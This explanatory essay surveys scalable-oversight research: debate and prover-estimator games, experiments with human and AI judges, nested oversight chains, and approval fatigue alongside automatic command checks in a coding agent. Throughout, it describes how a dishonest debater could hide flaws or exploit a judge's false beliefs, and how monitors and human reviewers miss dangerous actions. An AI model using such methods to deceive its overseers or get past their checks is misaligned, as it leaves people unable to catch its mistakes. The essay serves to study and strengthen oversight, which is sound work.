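With ten branches at each of four levels, the tree has 10,000 end points, and the judge checks one. B can follow the branches down to a false fact if the encyclopedia contains one; otherwise every path ends at a true fact and A wins. At a minute per fact, the judge needs one minute, while checking every fact would take 167 hours. The judge may also need to read the 40 claims along the path to understand the last one, but that takes only a few minutes.

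In this example, B could have named the false fact immediately, as a critic would. The rounds of debate are more useful when nobody has written out the details, as in a long argument that a bridge is safe. A full argument of this shape would contain 11,110 claims below the main one, but in a debate A writes only the 40 that B's choices require.

The judge's answer still conveys at most one bit. Debate gets more out of that bit by making it decide whether A's whole claim stands, while the competition between the models does the searching. This works only under several conditions:

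- The main claim has to follow from its parts, so B must be able to dispute the way A splits it.
- B has to try to win, because two models that cooperated could steer the judge away from a mistake.
- B has to be able to find the false branch.
- The judge has to get the last question right.

Matters of taste may not meet the first condition. A poem can have ten good lines and still be bad, so the publisher can't settle whether the poem is good by debating one line. A critic can still point out something the annotator overlooked, and the annotator can decide how much it matters.

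### Mistakes that nobody can locate

B may know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose A argues that 8,051 is prime by making nine smaller claims: it has no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 19, and so on up to 89. These ranges are enough because a number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. Only the ninth claim is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

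Anyone can find the factor of such a small number by trying the possibilities. With a number hundreds of digits long, the search may be hopeless, even though a quick test shows that factors exist. B then knows that one of A's claims is false but can only guess which. If exactly one of a tree's 10,000 end points is false, B's guess will find it once in 10,000 times, and A will win the rest. A can win this way without knowing where the mistake is either.

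This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by ruling against A whenever B claims that A's argument contains a mistake but can't locate it, because B could make the same claim about a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a different game. Model A, now called the prover, still splits the problem into parts. Model B, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of picking one to dispute. The prover then has to choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the next round is about that part.

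Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Together these estimates imply one false claim on average, so the estimator can reject a conclusion that needs all ten to be true, even though it hasn't found the false one. The prover cannot reliably win by challenging one of the estimates, because it can't determine whether that claim is true.

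The estimates don't have to be perfect. In the paper's proof outline, if the prover hides a mistake again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, each error is at most 0.01, so ten errors add up to at most 0.1.

The guarantee requires that the main answer not depend on very small changes in these probabilities. An argument that fails if any one of thousands of steps is wrong may not meet this condition. The result also assumes that both models play the game well, which a developer would have to train them to do. The result removes one way for a dishonest model to win, but it does not make the judge any better at judging the final question.

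### Experiments with human and AI judges

Even very simple help can work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People who had this help did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. But people in 2022 had a lot of knowledge that the models lacked.

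*Confirmation bias* (2025) gives reason to doubt that such results will last. It reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that people's extra knowledge had probably contributed to the gains. In two new studies, participants knew that a model was usually but not always right. The methods tested gave no overall advantage, although showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants who researched online became more confident in the model's answers, even the incorrect ones.

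A fair test of a method for helping people judge a model's answers should also include people who accept whatever the model says. If the model is right 90% of the time, they will be too. A method that raises people's accuracy from 70% to 85% would then be worse than not checking at all, even though it improves on unaided judgment.

The best early evidence for critique came from programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code and describe them as a reviewer would, then used this material to train a critic model. On naturally occurring bugs, annotators preferred the critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that did not exist. Contractors working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports, so they helped mainly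 by filtering out its mistakes.

Decomposition has also helped people with code. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to break faulty programs into pieces that people could repair. With its help, non-experts fixed 33.3% more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast, matching experts who had no help.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on the same kind of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but hid the passage from the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two models that could read the passage argued for opposite answers, and the judges could see which of the models' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. By the usual formula, this raises the information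 in each judgment from 0.03 to 0.47 bits. When the team selected the models' arguments for persuasiveness, the models debated better and the judges became more accurate.

By contrast, more persuasive arguments made people less accurate in the first experiment by Wen and colleagues. An important difference is that Khan and colleagues' judges always heard the opposing argument. They could also rely on the genuine quotations, which may have mattered just as much.

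Debate seems less helpful when judges already have the facts but struggle with the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When only the debaters had read the relevant passage, judges also did better with debate than on their own. On mathematics, programming and logic, where judges and debaters had the same material, the comparison with judges answering alone gave mixed results. So there is better evidence that debate saves people reading time than that it lets them judge reasoning beyond their ability.

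People's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser, but sceptics gained much less than people with mainstream views. An average across judges can hide that a method helps people least when they start out mistaken.

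### Supervising a much stronger model

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the supervised model pulls ahead. They treat it as a contest and give the overseer and the other model Elo scores. An ordinary Elo score works like the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. If d is one player's score minus the other's, the first player wins with probability

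1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins 9% of the time. In the team's model, general ability improves a system's performance at oversight only within a certain range. Below that range, the system is too weak to do the task at all, and above it, further ability makes no difference. The team fitted this relationship to language models playing four games: debate, Wargames, Mafia (in which players look for a hidden enemy), and a search for deliberately hidden flaws in code.

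In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but more of them are needed, and each adds another chance of failure. Suppose the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, for example because it has more time, and the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. If the first overseer supervised the final model directly, the two would be evenly matched.

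| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 points | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work best here. Without the advantage, adding overseers lowers the success rate, from 9% with one step to 6% with two. These figures are invented and assume that the steps fail independently, but Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for their own games in a similar way. At a gap of 400 points, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for flawed code and 9.4% in Wargames.

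No people took part in these games, and changing the rules could change the rates a great deal, so the rates are not estimates of how likely oversight of a real product is to succeed. They do show that the type of task can matter more than the number of overseers, and that a chain of AI supervisors can be unreliable even when every link is the best available.

### One judgment that decides everything

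If a judge is right about the last fact 84% of the time, the verdict on the whole encyclopedia will be wrong 16% of the time. In an ordinary dataset, the same mistake would affect one label among thousands. The publisher can use some of the time it saved to ask more people. If five people check the fact and err independently, their majority will be right 97% of the time, and the five checks together still take only five minutes of work.

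Asking more people does not help if they share a false belief, and a debater can look for such beliefs. Suppose a judge is right about 9,900 of the encyclopedia's facts and firmly wrong about the other 100. A check of one random fact would go wrong 1% of the time. But if B wants to defeat an accurate encyclopedia, it can lead the judge to one of those 100 facts every time. A judge who believes goldfish have a three-second memory will reject a correct article that says they remember things for months. A can cite evidence, but the outcome depends on whether the judge accepts it.

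Average accuracy on random questions is a poor test of a judge for debates. A developer should also measure accuracy on questions that a capable opponent has chosen.

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers have to test by experiment whether honest debaters tend to win, because the result depends on how people reason and what misleads them, which a theory of ideal judges leaves out. They proposed using people as debaters as well as judges, so that the work could start before AI systems could debate well. Language models can now act as debaters, but the case for studying judges is stronger than it was, because a developer may base much larger decisions on each answer.

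Judges' abilities may also decline as they rely on AI. In Anthropic's research on its own staff, some employees worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. If that happens, a question small enough for today's reviewers to answer may be too hard for reviewers in a few years.

### When approval becomes a habit

Coding agents frequently ask people small questions. Anthropic's Claude Code, a program in which Claude writes and runs software, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Many users had also chosen to be asked less often, and a quarter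 of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits, while one that is "yes" 61% of the time can carry 0.96. People may also know more about whether a plan suits them than about whether a particular command is safe. Since a plan covers many commands, developers would learn more about users' preferences by recording their responses to plans than to individual commands.

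Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a language model to review commands, blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%).

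Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even fresh testers missed five out of six, so breaks alone would not solve the problem. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people working on their own projects. The company was also using the results to promote its automatic check. Still, if a developer had used these approvals as training labels, 86% of the dangerous commands would have been labeled acceptable.

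Testers added little to the automatic check. They caught six (5%) of the 116 commands it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

People easily miss rare problems, even when looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An automatic filter can help by raising the share of real problems among the cases people see. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of one such filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

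Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. If a person had to approve them all and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about nine would get through. A filter with the earlier version's error rates would flag about 48 actions, eight of them dangerous, and a reviewer could spend several minutes on each flagged action. The filter would still miss about two dangerous actions, so the reviewer should also check some of the actions it passed.

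The developer must also decide what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. The check was less accurate in testing when it also read the agent's messages and tool output. A human reviewer could likewise judge the command before reading the agent's reasons for it. If the reviewer needs an argument to understand the command, a second model can argue against running it, because evaluators who heard only one side did badly in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

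Harmless fakes like Anthropic's can serve as golden questions for reviewers. One fake in every 50 requests adds 2% to the reviewers' work. After 100 fakes, the developer could estimate a catch rate of 13.6% to within about seven percentage points.
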